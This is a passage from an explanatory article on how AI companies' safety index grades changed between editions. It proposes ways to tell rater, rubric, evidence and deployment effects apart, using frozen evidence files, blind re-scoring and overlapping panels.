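| Current harms | C- | C | C+ | B- |
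| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | C | B- | B |
| Information sharing | B | B- | A- | B+ |
| Overall score | at least 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

Scores fell most in risk assessment, where OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped from a B to a C+. The experts may have become stricter there, or the two companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly. Google DeepMind kept its C+ in risk assessment, which is slight evidence against the experts having become stricter with every company.

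Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, although its grade changed in all six domains. Four grades rose and two fell, and these changes almost cancelled out, so the overall score alone makes the rating look extremely stable. It also can't show whether the changes came from the company, the evidence or the panel.

Evidence may have mattered more for xAI, whose score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. In 2026, xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. The experts also criticised its conduct and its weak risk assessment, so the missing survey probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

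### How to tell the causes apart

An organisation can separate the four causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the hospital's chatbot scored 62 out of 100 last year and 60 this year. With invented numbers, the steps between the two scores might look like this:

| What the raters score | Score | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's file, rubric and panel, as published | 62 | | |
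| The same file and rubric, same panel again | 61 | −1 | Raters' own inconsistency |
| The same file and rubric, this year's panel | 58 | −3 | Change of panel |
| The same file, this year's rubric and panel | 51 | −7 | Change of rubric |
| Last year's chatbot, with evidence that has since come to light | 56 | +5 | Change of evidence |
| This year's chatbot and file | 60 | +4 | Change of deployment |

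The chatbot improved by 4 points, but its published score fell slightly because the panel changed and the rubric became stricter. The order of the steps can affect the result, because a new rubric may lower the score more for a file with few documents than for a full one. The last step is fair only if the hospital supplies the same kinds of documents for both years.

This requires *frozen evidence files*, which are dated copies of everything the raters saw. Links aren't enough, because companies revise and delete web pages.

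The raters should also re-score old files without seeing the earlier scores or knowing which files are old. Wunder and colleagues' method of mixing old cases with new ones would work here. The hospital's name is easy to remove, but a panel will recognise OpenAI from its policy. An expert who re-scores last year's file after a scandal may also judge it more harshly in hindsight. A shorter gap between scorings reduces that risk but makes raters more likely to remember their first score.

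Panels also need to overlap between editions. If the whole panel changes and nobody re-scores an old file, the organisers can't tell whether scores fell because the raters were stricter or because the companies did worse. They can work out whether the newcomers are stricter if at least half of the raters stay on and everyone scores some of the same old files.

Finally, organisations should publish each expert's scores. They could give each expert a permanent code name, so that readers can follow an expert from one edition to the next without learning who it is. Wunder and colleagues released their participants' ratings under pseudonyms. With only seven well-known experts, some readers might still guess who gave which score.

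Re-scoring one file would say little about whether a panel had become harsher. If a panel's score for a file has a typical error of 4 points, the difference between two scorings has a typical error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Averaging over 30 files reduces this to about 1 point. With nine companies, as in the Future of Life Institute's index, it would be 1.9 points, so the organisers could probably detect a 5-point increase in harshness but not a 2-point one.
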